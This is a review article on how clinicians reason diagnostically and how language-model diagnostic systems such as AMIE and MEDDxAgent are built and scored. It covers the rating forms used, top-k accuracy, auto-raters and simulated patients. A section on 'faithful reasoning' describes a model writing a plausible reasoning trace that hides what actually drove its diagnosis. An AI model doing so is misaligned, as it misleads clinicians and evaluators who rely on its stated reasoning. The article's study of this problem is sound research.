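# Language models in diagnostic conversation: the evidence from AMIE, MEDDxAgent and multi-agent systems

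## Diagnosis by conversation and the stages of a clinician's reasoning

Medical diagnosis means finding the condition that explains a patient's complaint. Much of it happens in conversation. The patient describes a problem, the clinician asks about it, and the answers narrow the possibilities before anyone draws blood or orders a scan. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now take the clinician's role by questioning a patient, following up on the answers and proposing a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Researchers can count how often the list is right, but it is harder to tell whether the models reason the way clinicians do, partly because researchers have argued for fifty years about how clinicians reason.

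### The consultation and the differential

A consultation opens with the chief complaint, the reason the patient gives for coming, such as breathlessness on the stairs. The clinician then takes a history, asking when the breathlessness began and what brings it on, then about past illness, medicines, family and circumstances such as work or smoking. After that, the clinician usually does a physical examination and sometimes orders tests.

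Throughout, the clinician keeps a differential diagnosis, or differential, which is a ranked list of conditions that could explain the complaint. For the breathless patient, it might include heart failure, anaemia, asthma and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot lodged in the lung). A condition can be listed because it is dangerous, even if it is not among the most likely. A textbook from the University of Washington has students list the most lethal causes alongside the most probable ones. The list guides what the clinician asks and tests, so a doctor who leaves pulmonary embolism off it will probably not look for one.

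*Diagnostic error* (2020), an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, fits diagnosis into a single sentence: elicit information, formulate a differential, select a final diagnosis according to what the findings predict. Fuller accounts add what happens in between, and the usual sequence then has five stages:

1. Gathering information from the patient's history, the examination and any records.
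2. Forming hypotheses, that is, conditions that could explain the findings so far.
3. Testing the hypotheses with questions, examinations or laboratory tests that could tell them apart.
4. Revising the differential as results come in, which may mean adding a condition nobody had thought of.
5. Deciding on a diagnosis, or on what to do while the diagnosis stays uncertain.

Clinicians repeat the middle stages of this sequence several times in one visit. According to the same article, up to one in seven clinical encounters involves some form of diagnostic error, so a model that resembles a clinician can still be wrong.

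In a dialogue, a language model receives the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, then predicts its response one word or word fragment at a time. When the patient replies, the model receives the whole transcript again with the reply added. This process doesn't require the model to keep a differential diagnosis, though many models write a reasoning trace, which is working text produced before the answer. Developers can also build an agent, which is a language model given a role, instructions and sometimes tools, that acts over several steps. For example, it might update a summary of the patient in one step and choose a question in the next.

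### Early hypotheses

In the early 1970s, research groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University began to observe clinicians solving cases. Norman (2005) describes their methods in *Research in clinical reasoning*. Experienced doctors and students at several levels interviewed people trained to play patients. At Michigan State the participants thought aloud as they worked, while at McMaster they watched a videotape of the interview afterwards and recalled what they had been thinking. Both groups found that the clinicians had several diagnoses in mind within a few minutes and gathered the rest of their information to rule these in or out. Psychologists call this hypothetico-deductive reasoning, and its classic statement is *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), by Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka.

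The method is "deductive" because each hypothesis predicts findings that should be present if it is true. The clinician then looks for those findings, as *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002) explains. Heart failure predicts swollen ankles and trouble breathing when lying flat, while asthma predicts wheezing. A doctor considering both has a reason to ask how many pillows the patient sleeps on.

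Later studies measured how early physicians form hypotheses. Gruppen and colleagues (1988) found that primary care physicians had the correct diagnosis from the chief complaint alone in 78% of cases. Pelaccia and colleagues (2014) recorded emergency physicians with head-mounted cameras, then reviewed the video with them. The physicians formed a quarter of their hypotheses before meeting the patient and three quarters in the first five minutes of the encounter.

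Students formed early hypotheses and tested them just as experienced doctors did, so the method itself did not distinguish experts from novices. According to Norman, experts' hypotheses were better, but not more numerous or quicker, and the accuracy of the early ones strongly predicted the final conclusion. Skill on one case also carried over poorly to others. Correlations between performance on different problems typically ranged from 0.1 to 0.3, and even at 0.3, one result accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. Elstein called this content specificity, and it is what one would expect if diagnostic skill consisted largely of knowing about particular diseases.

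Sprafka's 1973 Michigan State doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization*, had already pointed in this direction. How early subjects formed their first hypothesis, and how many they formed, made little difference. Groves and colleagues later compared family physicians with residents, who are doctors still in specialist training. Although the residents were more accurate at gathering and interpreting data, the family physicians were more accurate at generating hypotheses and more accurate overall.

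If good and bad diagnosticians follow the same procedure, an observer can learn little about the quality of a language model's diagnoses by watching it follow that procedure. The observer also cannot infer from a correct diagnosis what procedure the model used.

### Illness scripts and two kinds of thinking

Once the general procedure had failed to explain expertise, researchers turned to what experts know and how they store it. One proposal was the illness script. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) defines it as a mental scenario of a disease that covers the circumstances in which it arises, what then goes wrong in the body, and the signs, symptoms and management options that follow. A script for pulmonary embolism might begin with a person lying in bed for a week after surgery. A clot forms in a leg vein and travels to the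 lung, and sudden breathlessness and sharp chest pain follow. When enough of a patient's story fits the script, the diagnosis comes to mind without deliberate search.

That is pattern recognition. Accounts differ on whether the doctor matches the new patient to particular patients seen before or to an abstract prototype of the disease, and Elstein and Schwarz find evidence for both. They think experienced physicians probably save explicit hypothesis testing for difficult cases. Which cases are difficult depends on what the individual doctor knows, so a dermatologist might immediately recognize a rash that a surgeon would have to investigate.

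Dual-process theory is an attempt to combine the two. It distinguishes fast, effortless and largely unconscious thinking (Type 1, or System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking that applies rules (Type 2, or System 2). According to Schmidt and Mamede, Type 1 thinking generates diagnostic hypotheses and Type 2 thinking checks them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning published in October 2026, still calls dual-process theory the dominant model.

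The evidence is poor for a popular version of the theory, which holds that mistakes come from the fast system and that slowing down would prevent them. In several experiments, Ilgen, Norman and others told some doctors to be systematic and thorough and others to go as fast as they could, and the two groups were equally accurate. Extreme time pressure did worsen novices' performance in a later study. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) argue that errors arise in both kinds of thinking and come from a lack of access to the right knowledge. They also argue that the two modes are not independent processes and only reflect the kind of knowledge the doctor retrieves. *Augmentation or erosion?* takes a middle position, in which biases and gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure to a comparable degree.

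### Doubts about the sequence

Clinicians often seem not to go through the five stages in order. Pelaccia's emergency physicians formed hypotheses before they saw the patient, and so before they had gathered most of their information. *Data-Driven Hypothesis Generation in Clinical Research* summarises work by Vimla Patel's group, in which novices reasoned from hypotheses back to the data, while experts reasoned forward from the data and usually skipped steps. According to *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, an article from October 2026, general practitioners often recognise a disease before they consciously analyse its features. The article finds only "some empirical evidence" for hypothetico-deductive reasoning, by some clinicians in complex cases. Norman also cites a study in which both experts and novices used hypothesis testing, pattern recognition and decision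 trees that start from the presenting problem. Of the three, hypothesis testing had the weakest link with accurate diagnosis.

Researchers have not agreed on a replacement. *A universal model of diagnostic reasoning* (2009) acknowledges that four decades of research had not produced a consensus.

Much of the evidence that doctors skip steps comes from what they say while they think. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) notes that the steps of clinical reasoning happen fast, that clinicians rarely document them, and that they may not be apparent even to the person doing the reasoning. Verbal reports therefore cannot show whether an expert skipped a stage or went through it without mentioning it. The research does support a looser account than the textbook sequence, in which doctors form hypotheses early and use them to guide at least some of their questions, and the balance between recognition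 and deliberate testing varies with the case and the doctor.

### How much an answer should change the differential

Whatever order clinicians follow, Bayes's theorem provides a standard for how far a new finding should change their estimate of the probability of a disease. It combines the probability of the disease before the finding with the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the patient has the disease, divided by its probability if the patient does not.

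Take the breathless patient again, with figures that are purely illustrative. The clinician gives pulmonary embolism a probability of 20% and asks whether one calf has been swollen. Suppose 60% of patients with an embolism would answer yes, against 20% of patients whose breathlessness has some other cause. A yes is then three times as likely if the condition is present, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

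- Odds before the answer: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- Odds after a yes: 0.25 × 3 = 0.75
- Probability after a yes: 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 43%

A yes more than doubles the probability, but the patient still probably has something else. A no has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5, which lowers the odds to 0.125 and the probability to about 11%. The question was worth asking because either answer would change the differential. If both groups of patients had been equally likely to say yes, the ratio would have been 1 and the clinician would have learned nothing about the embolism. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* uses this principle to choose questions, treating as most valuable those whose answers do most to confirm or challenge a hypothesis.

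A clinician can multiply the ratios for several findings only if the findings are independent once the diagnosis is fixed. Calf swelling and calf pain tend to occur together, so multiplying by both ratios would count much of the same evidence twice.

Elstein and Schwarz think that probably only a minority of clinicians use a Bayesian approach in daily practice. In case discussions, doctors tend to revise their probabilities by less than Bayes' theorem implies, which psychologists call conservatism. A conservative doctor in the example might stop at 30%. Doctors also give more weight to information that arrives late in a case, although the order doesn't affect the theorem's result. Elstein and Schwarz caution that nobody has established how common these mistakes are.

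### Premature closure

The best-known failure to revise is premature closure, settling on a diagnosis before testing the alternatives adequately. Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy*, designed an experiment to provoke it. They gave four complex written cases to 75 people: 25 third-year medical students, 25 residents in internal medicine and 25 faculty physicians. The first four rounds of information narrowed the possible diagnoses, and findings from the fifth round on contradicted the earlier ones.

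The three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, though with 25 participants in each, the study could have missed a modest advantage for the faculty. The participants who got the cases right tended to keep longer differentials, ask for more rounds of information and change their leading diagnosis when the evidence contradicted it. Krupat and colleagues conclude that persistence and openness matter and that teachers should cultivate them. The evidence for this is a correlation, and what looks like openness could partly be knowledge, since a participant who knows the rarer disease will find it easier to switch to it.

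Randomised experiments give firmer evidence that a wrong starting point does harm. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, 44 physicians worked through a simulated emergency. In the control group, 20 of 21 (95%) reached the correct diagnosis, compared with 15 of the 23 (65%) who had first heard an incorrect one. Six of those 23 repeated the incorrect diagnosis. The investigators stopped the trial at an interim analysis because the difference had crossed a preset boundary, and trials stopped early for that reason tend to overstate the size of an effect. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations for such errors. They put eye-catching but misleading findings in written cases for 58 medical students and recorded reading time. If students settle on a diagnosis too early, they should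 spend less time on a biased case; if the misleading finding makes them weigh competing hypotheses, they should spend more. The researchers concluded that premature closure was the better explanation.

In *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* (Bass, Geddes and colleagues, 2013), nine nephrologists and six residents gave a first diagnosis for ten kidney cases and then analysed the rest of each case. Accuracy rose from 31.1% to 65.6% among the nephrologists and from 40.0% to 70.0% among the residents. But the participants also received more data between the two answers, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from thinking harder. A study by Monteiro and colleagues suggests that much of the gain came from the new data. Residents in that study could go back over cases they had diagnosed at speed, without new findings, and they changed their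 diagnosis in only 8% of the cases they had got wrong.

Faults in a clinician's reasoning are also surprisingly hard for others to recognise. Zwaan and colleagues asked experts in diagnostic error to identify the biases in written accounts of doctors at work, and the experts' agreement was close to zero. The experts also found twice as many biases when the account ended in a wrong diagnosis, though the reasoning up to that point was identical. Clinicians who grade a language model's reasoning are likely to have the same trouble, at least when they know how the case turned out.

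### Whether physicians know when they are right

A clinician relies on confidence in a diagnosis to decide when to stop asking questions. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* gives the example of a physician who estimates that 10% of their first diagnoses are wrong, and 10% of them are.

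Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005), in *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?*, tested this with 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 faculty internists at three academic medical centres. Each participant wrote a differential diagnosis for nine difficult cases and indicated how confident they were. According to Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct*, confidence matched correctness in 68% of cases. The rate was 78% for students, 64% for faculty and 63% for residents. The students' rate was probably highest because the cases were too hard for them and they knew they were guessing. When confidence and correctness didn't match, participants more often doubted a correct diagnosis than felt certain of a wrong one.

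CRICO's *Bold and Wrong* presents a 2013 study by Meyer and colleagues as a lesson in overconfidence. In the study, 118 general internists worked through four written cases, two easier and two harder. Each case was released in four phases: history, physical examination, general tests and definitive tests. After every phase, the physicians listed one to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. The more confident they were, the fewer additional tests they requested.

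The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When hardly any doctors get a case right, almost any confidence counts as overconfidence, and underconfidence is nearly impossible. A confidence rating of 6.4 out of ten is also not quite a claim to be right 64% of the time. Both teams deliberately chose hard cases, so their figures do not describe ordinary clinical practice. They do show that a doctor's confidence is a weak signal of whether the diagnosis is correct.

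### Three meanings of following the stages

The claim that a language model follows the stages of clinical reasoning could mean that it takes the steps in the same order as a clinician, that it uses evidence properly, or that the reasoning it writes down is genuine. Any one of these could be true of a model without the others, and each needs different evidence.

*Stage order* means that the model carries out the steps of diagnosis in the same sequence as clinicians. The evidence would be a record of the whole consultation, with the differential written out at every turn, showing that the model collects information, forms hypotheses, asks questions that separate them, and only then commits to a diagnosis. This is the easiest of the claims to establish and perhaps the least interesting, because developers can write the order into the instructions. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of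 a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, Google's conversational system, in a Boston clinic, using prompts that take it through five set phases. An orderly transcript from such a system is mostly evidence about its design. Experts also skip steps, so a model that departs from the order isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

*Evidence use* means that each new finding changes the model's hypotheses and next question as it should. The natural test is to rerun a consultation with one answer changed. If the patient now denies any swelling in the calf, pulmonary embolism should move down the differential and the next question should reflect that. A medically irrelevant change should have little effect. The same findings in a different order should lead to about the same differential, and contradictory findings halfway through, as in Krupat's cases, should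 displace the leading diagnosis. High final accuracy is not enough to show good evidence use, because a model might name the right condition from the chief complaint and make no use of the answers to the twenty questions that follow.

Whether a model revises its estimates as it should depends on the standard used. The review *Clinical Reasoning* separates descriptive research, which studies what physicians do, from prescriptive research, which sets an ideal and measures how far physicians stray from it. A model that moved from 20% to 43% on the calf question would meet the Bayesian ideal, but it would be less like a clinician, since many doctors adjust their estimates too little. The ideal is presumably the better standard for patients.

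*Faithful reasoning* means that the reasoning a model writes down is what produced its diagnosis. A sensible-looking trace does not establish this, since the model could reach its answer another way and write a plausible justification. Experimenters can get better evidence by changing a step in the trace and checking whether the diagnosis changes to match. They can also add a non-medical hint about the answer to the prompt. If the diagnosis follows the hint but the trace never mentions it, the trace has left out something that influenced the diagnosis.

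Doctors' accounts of their own reasoning may also be incomplete. *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, an eye-tracking study, assumes that clinicians are not fully aware of the steps they take, so it measured where doctors looked instead of asking them. Sprafka found that thinking aloud had little overall effect on her subjects' performance, which supports it as a method but does not show that what they said was complete. An experimenter can run the same case through a language model a hundred times and change one line, which is not possible with a doctor, who would remember the patient.

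## How diagnostic conversations are scored

Most of the measures researchers use to score diagnostic conversations cover the final diagnosis or the doctor's manner. Few cover how the doctor gets from a patient's answer to the next question, so much of the published evidence is only indirect evidence of how language models reason.

### Comparing a model with physicians

Medical schools test consultation skills with the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates talk to actors who play patients from written scenarios, and examiners rate each consultation on a standard form. All candidates see the same cases, so their scores are comparable.

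In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) used this format to compare Google's AMIE with 20 primary care physicians. Their 159 scenarios came from India, Canada and the United Kingdom. Each had a reference diagnosis, which counted as correct, and a set of acceptable alternatives. An actor played each scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician, for up to 20 minutes each time. This crossover design ensured that neither side got easier cases. Tu and colleagues randomised the order because an actor might tell the story differently the second time.

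The actors did not know whether they were talking to AMIE or a physician, and both AMIE and the physicians were told not to reveal whether they were human. After each conversation, the actor filled in a rating form, and AMIE or the physician submitted a differential diagnosis of three to ten conditions and a plan for tests and treatment. Three specialists in the relevant field then rated both consultations in random order, without knowing which was AMIE's.

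This kind of blinding is imperfect. AMIE wrote far more than the physicians did, and a specialist who has read several transcripts may learn to recognise it. Tu and colleagues suggest that AMIE's long, neatly structured messages could partly explain its high ratings for empathy. Text chat also deprived the physicians of tone of voice and facial expression, and few were used to consulting that way. Although both sides used the same channel, the study did not test how AMIE compares with a doctor seeing patients in person.

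The specialists also had access to the answer key. Examiners need one to mark consistently, but it makes them prone to the hindsight bias that Zwaan and colleagues found among experts in diagnostic error.

### The rating forms

Actors in the AMIE study completed the General Medical Council patient questionnaire, which British doctors use to collect feedback from their patients. It covers politeness, listening, explanation and honesty, and whether the patient would happily see the doctor again. One item is "assessing your medical condition", but a patient can judge only whether the doctor seemed to do this well, so a doctor with a good manner could get full marks despite making the wrong diagnosis.

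The specialists' main form came from the Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills (PACES), which the Royal College of Physicians uses to examine doctors in the UK. On five-point scales, specialists rate how well the doctor elicited the presenting complaint, past illnesses, family history, medicines and symptoms elsewhere in the body. They also rate the explanations, the differential diagnosis, the management plan and the handling of the patient's concerns. The top mark for each part of the history goes to a doctor who is thorough, systematic and fluent, which mostly rewards coverage. An expert who reached the diagnosis in four well-chosen questions might therefore lose marks, while a doctor could earn the top mark by working down a memorised list without using any answer to choose the next question.

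The patient-centred communication rubric comes from a published review of best practice. Its six headings are fostering the relationship, gathering information, providing information, making decisions, responding to emotions and helping patients manage their own illness. Under "gathering information", specialists look for open-ended questions, active listening and interest in the patient's view of the problem. Patients benefit from all three, but a doctor can show them without having formed any diagnostic hypothesis.

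Tu and colleagues added a diagnosis and management form, on which specialists compare the differential with the answer key, judge the proposed tests and treatments, and note whether the doctor made anything up. This form comes closest to measuring reasoning, but it covers the differential submitted after the conversation. None of the forms records the differential from turn to turn, so they can't show whether a particular answer from the patient changed it.

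Later studies of AMIE have kept most of this material. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reuses many of the same questions, while *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) replaces the communication rubric with one for management reasoning. The rubric in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) includes a domain that the text-chat forms lack, "perception and examination". AMIE scored 0.74 on it by video and 0.41 by text. The two versions scored almost the same on history-taking, 0.86 and 0.85, so a form limited to history-taking would not have shown the difference.

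When Brodeur and colleagues used the forms with real patients in their Boston clinic, clinicians gave AMIE the top rating for eliciting the presenting complaint in 97 of 98 conversations. When nearly every conversation gets the top rating, the form cannot distinguish a good interview from an excellent one or show that a newer model has improved. Patients gave lower ratings than clinicians on all four items that both groups scored.

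### When a diagnosis counts as correct

Studies usually summarize a set of differentials by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first k entries. In an example from *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), the preprint of the AMIE study, the patient has fever, sweats and a headache, and the reference diagnosis is influenza. The differential begins with viral meningitis, bacterial meningitis and severe influenza, so it fails at k = 1 and succeeds at k = 3. Tu and colleagues also scored each list against the acceptable alternatives. These include meningitis for this patient, so the list succeeds at k = 1 by that standard.

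Somebody still has to decide whether "severe influenza" matches "influenza". Many researchers use the Bond/Graber scale, which gives a differential 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5 points depending on how close it comes. The specialists in the AMIE study chose between five very similar descriptions, but the actor study and the clinic study drew the line in different places:

| Bond/Graber score | Closest entry in the differential | Match in the actor study | Match in the clinic study |
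|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The reference diagnosis | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Very close, but not exact | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Closely related, and might have helped | Yes | No |
| 2 | Related, but unlikely to help | No | No |
| 0 | Nothing related | No | No |

A diagnosis list scored 3 counts as correct in one study and incorrect in the other, so their accuracy figures are not directly comparable. The cutoff matters less for comparisons within a study. For example, AMIE was still more accurate than the physicians when Tu and colleagues required an exact match.

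### The length of the list

Top-k accuracy does not penalise wrong entries, so adding conditions to the end of a list can raise the score but never lower it. In the AMIE study, AMIE listed ten conditions, while the physicians listed at least three and averaged 5.36. Both sides therefore had the same number of chances to be right up to k = 3, but at k = 10 AMIE had about twice as many as the average physician. This favours AMIE in comparisons at large k, for a reason that may have little to do with diagnostic skill.

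AMIE's lead in the specialists' ratings was already significant at k = 1, so differences in list length cannot fully explain it, but they do make the gap at k = 10 hard to interpret. A short list may also be deliberate, because in practice each extra condition can lead to another test.

Brodeur and colleagues dealt with this by cutting the two differentials for each patient to the length of the shorter one before clinicians compared them. Equal lengths also helped to hide which list came from AMIE. The paper reports that clinicians guessed the source in 84% of cases, and did so correctly in 59% of all cases. The 59% is close to chance because its denominator includes the cases in which nobody guessed. About 70% of the guesses were right, so the blinding was weaker than the 59% suggests.

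### Progress over several rounds

A system that revises its differential repeatedly needs a measure of how the list improves. Rose, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MEDDxAgent*, proposed one for their own system, which questions a simulated patient in rounds. It uses the rank of the reference diagnosis after each round, and a diagnosis outside the top ten counts as rank 11. If r₁ is the rank in the first differential and rₙ the rank in the last, the score for one patient is:

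Progress = [(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (rₙ₋₁ − rₙ)] / (n − 1)

Rose and colleagues measure progress as the average number of places the reference diagnosis rises per round, then average this over all patients. A diagnosis missing from the list counts as rank 11. If the reference diagnosis is missing from a patient's first list, fourth in the second and second in the third, progress for that patient is ((11 − 4) + (4 − 2)) / 2 = 4.5 places per round.

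Now suppose the second round changes nothing, so the ranks are 11, 11 and 2. Progress is (0 + 9) / 2, which is again 4.5. Each middle rank is added once and subtracted once, so the formula reduces to (r₁ − rₙ) / (n − 1), and the score depends only on the first rank, the last rank and the number of rounds. A system that found the right diagnosis and then demoted it, with ranks of 11, 1 and 2, would also score 4.5. A system that ranks the right diagnosis first throughout scores zero, so a poor opening guess leaves more room for a good score.

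### Confidence and uncertainty

Two other measures use the probabilities a model assigns to its diagnoses. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the diagnosis was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better.

Imagine two models that each diagnose ten patients and get seven right. The first gives a probability of 70% every time and the second gives 95%:

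- First model: (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21
- Second model: (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 ≈ 0.27

Their top-1 accuracy is identical, but the second model has the worse score because it was so sure of its three mistakes.

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the differential. It is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a model gives pulmonary embolism 50% and heart failure and asthma 25% each, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If the patient's next answer changes the probabilities to 90%, 5% and 5%, the entropy falls to about 0.57 bits.

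Unlike the Brier score, entropy does not depend on the reference diagnosis. It would fall by the same amount if the model had assigned the 90% to the wrong disease. A steady decline during a conversation shows that the model is becoming more certain, which is good only if it favours the correct diagnosis.

### Language models as raters

Specialists' time is expensive, so many researchers use an auto-rater, a language model that scores another system's answers. In the AMIE study, Tu and colleagues gave Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, the reference diagnosis and a diagnosis from the list, and asked it to answer yes or no to whether the listed diagnosis was correct.

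On the first diagnosis alone, AMIE's lead over the physicians was statistically significant in the specialists' ratings (P = 0.0017) but not in the auto-rater's (P = 0.14). P is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the two sides were equally accurate. Tu and colleagues call the differences between the specialists' and the auto-rater's accuracy figures marginal and note that the overall trends agree. But in the auto-rater's scores, AMIE's lead became significant only when at least the top four diagnoses were counted (k = 4), and by then some of the physicians' lists had run out. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact cut-off, since P was 0.06 at k = 3.

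 Even so, the auto-rater's support for AMIE is weakest where the two sides had equal chances.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from different standards for a match. Under the specialists' threshold, closely related conditions counted as matches, while the auto-rater had to decide whether a diagnosis was correct. Its instructions allowed an answer more specific than the reference but gave no rule for a broader one, such as "acute coronary syndrome" when the reference is angina. Tu and colleagues also used the auto-rater to investigate where AMIE's advantage came from, so the choice of rater matters beyond this comparison.

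Later work suggests that auto-raters are most dependable on narrow tasks. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), language models performed tasks such as finding a diagnosis's position in a list with a precision of at least 0.95, although only one clinician checked them. Judging the quality of an open-ended answer is harder. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared models with physicians on five such tasks. On one set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point marking scheme, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the physicians on 68% of responses, about as often as physicians agreed with each other. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them on only 30% and 28%.

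No simple correction would fix this. Claude was the harshest of the three on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, giving an average score of 71% where physicians gave 88%, but it was more lenient than physicians on emergency cases. Buckley and colleagues got better results by training a smaller model on physicians' scores from 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians on the journal cases rose from 82% to 92%, which matched the agreement among physicians. However, a model trained this way also learns the physicians' biases. "Agreement" on these cases meant scores within one point on the Bond/Graber scale, so a 3 and a 4 counted as agreement even though the clinic study would have counted one as a miss and the other as a match.

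Agreement also depends on which humans the auto-rater is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which auto-raters agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one study, an auto-rater agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Correlation can also overstate agreement, because a rater who gave every answer one point too many would still have a perfect correlation. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), physicians' and auto-raters' scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.86 on one dataset. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking auto-raters separately on each criterion, and cites a study in which the best of five auto-raters matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria.

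Physicians' scores also vary. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of language models agreed with the original expert panels more closely than a second human panel did, though the second panel scored only 30 cases. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The auto-rater reached 0.86 against the majority of three physicians, while individual physicians averaged 0.81 against their colleagues. Physicians agreed least on how well a model had applied the evidence, with kappas from 0.48 to 0.69, so neither human nor automated scores for this part of the grading deserve much confidence yet.

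### Language models as patients

Patient actors are expensive too, so many researchers replace them with a simulated patient, a language model that answers questions from a stored case file. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) lists known faults of simulated patients, including invented facts, inconsistent characters and unrealistic behaviour. An invented symptom could lead a good interviewer to pursue the wrong disease, and a simulated patient that recites its whole file at the first question would hide poor interviewing.

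One way to keep a simulated patient from inventing symptoms during the conversation is to write its lines in advance. In *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026), one model writes patient-like statements for each symptom before the conversation begins, and another selects among them when the interviewer asks a question. As a result, patients vary somewhat less in how they express themselves.

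Researchers also need to check whether a simulated patient talks like a real one, but privacy rules make real consultations hard to obtain. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* uses conversations with human actors as the reference instead. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), a language model rated the simulated patients, and six people without medical training rated a small set as a check. These six could judge whether the dialogue sounded natural, but could hardly judge whether someone with the disease would describe it that way. The form in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), a study of psychiatric assessment, rates the simulated patient's fidelity to the case and manner of speaking separately from the interviewer's diagnosis, which is useful because the simulated patient's answers may be what caused a wrong diagnosis.

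The patient's behaviour can change the results considerably. *VeriSim* (2026) made simulated patients communicate less clearly. The accuracy of Meditron-70B, a medical language model, fell from 78.4% to 62.8%, and the smaller BioMistral-7B fell from 64.2% to 41.8%. Human evaluators rated the simulated conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism. This supports the realism of individual conversations but does not show how often real patients are this unclear, so the size of the drop in practice is unknown.

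### What a correct diagnosis can show

All accuracy figures depend on who sets the reference diagnosis. In an OSCE, the scenario's writer sets it in advance. The answer is certain, but the writer has also chosen symptoms to fit it, and real patients' symptoms often fit less neatly. For real patients, the reference has to come from later evidence, such as the chart review that Brodeur and colleagues carried out eight weeks after each visit. Chouayfati and colleagues label each reference diagnosis by its origin, so users can tell verified hospital discharge diagnoses from preliminary emergency department ones.

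Even with a perfect reference, a correct diagnosis is weak evidence of the reasoning behind it. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the opening of each of 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, about 40 words or fewer out of a typical 1,080. The model's top-ten list earned credit in 42% of cases, compared with 14% for its top three and 12% for its first diagnosis alone, so scoring a long list can be generous. The journal published the cases after GPT-5's training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. Buckley and colleagues suggest that it matches a few details, such as age and main symptom, to a typical picture of a disease.

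Gruppen and colleagues found that doctors do this too, and there is nothing wrong with a good early hypothesis. But a high final score on such cases does not show that the model used the evidence.

Chouayfati and colleagues propose scoring the questions as well as the diagnosis. Their example is a patient with a three-week headache from giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. In one dialogue, the interviewer asks about scalp tenderness, jaw pain and vision, and reaches the correct diagnosis. In the other, the interviewer assumes migraine or tension headache, asks about stress and screen time, and misses the arteritis. Under their proposed reliability score, a system gets credit only if its diagnosis is right and it has asked about enough of the symptoms associated with the disease. Committing to a diagnosis before asking about a minimum of these symptoms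 counts as premature closure.

They have not yet compared models on these measures, and the design has weaknesses. A symptom's weight depends on how often it occurs in the disease, not on how well it distinguishes that disease from others. Fatigue, for example, might earn many points although its likelihood ratio is close to 1. An expert who recognised the arteritis after two questions could fail for asking too few. The score also records which symptoms the interviewer asked about, so a model can score well by asking the right questions even if it ignores the replies.

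## How AMIE is built to conduct a consultation

The design of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) can partly explain how it chooses its questions, which is hard to tell from a score given after a conversation. Google has described several different systems under this name in a series of papers. The first was a language model that Google trained specifically for medical dialogue. Later versions mostly run Google's general-purpose Gemini models inside a program that keeps notes and steers the conversation.

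### Training the first version

Tu and colleagues started with PaLM 2, an older Google language model, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further on examples of the work they wanted it to do. The examples included 11,450 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, 64 long answers to health questions and 65 summaries of intensive-care notes. For 191 of the exam questions, clinical experts had written out the reasoning that led to the answer. The examples also included a much larger body of text from real consultations, in the form of 89,027 transcripts of in-person visits to doctors in the United States.

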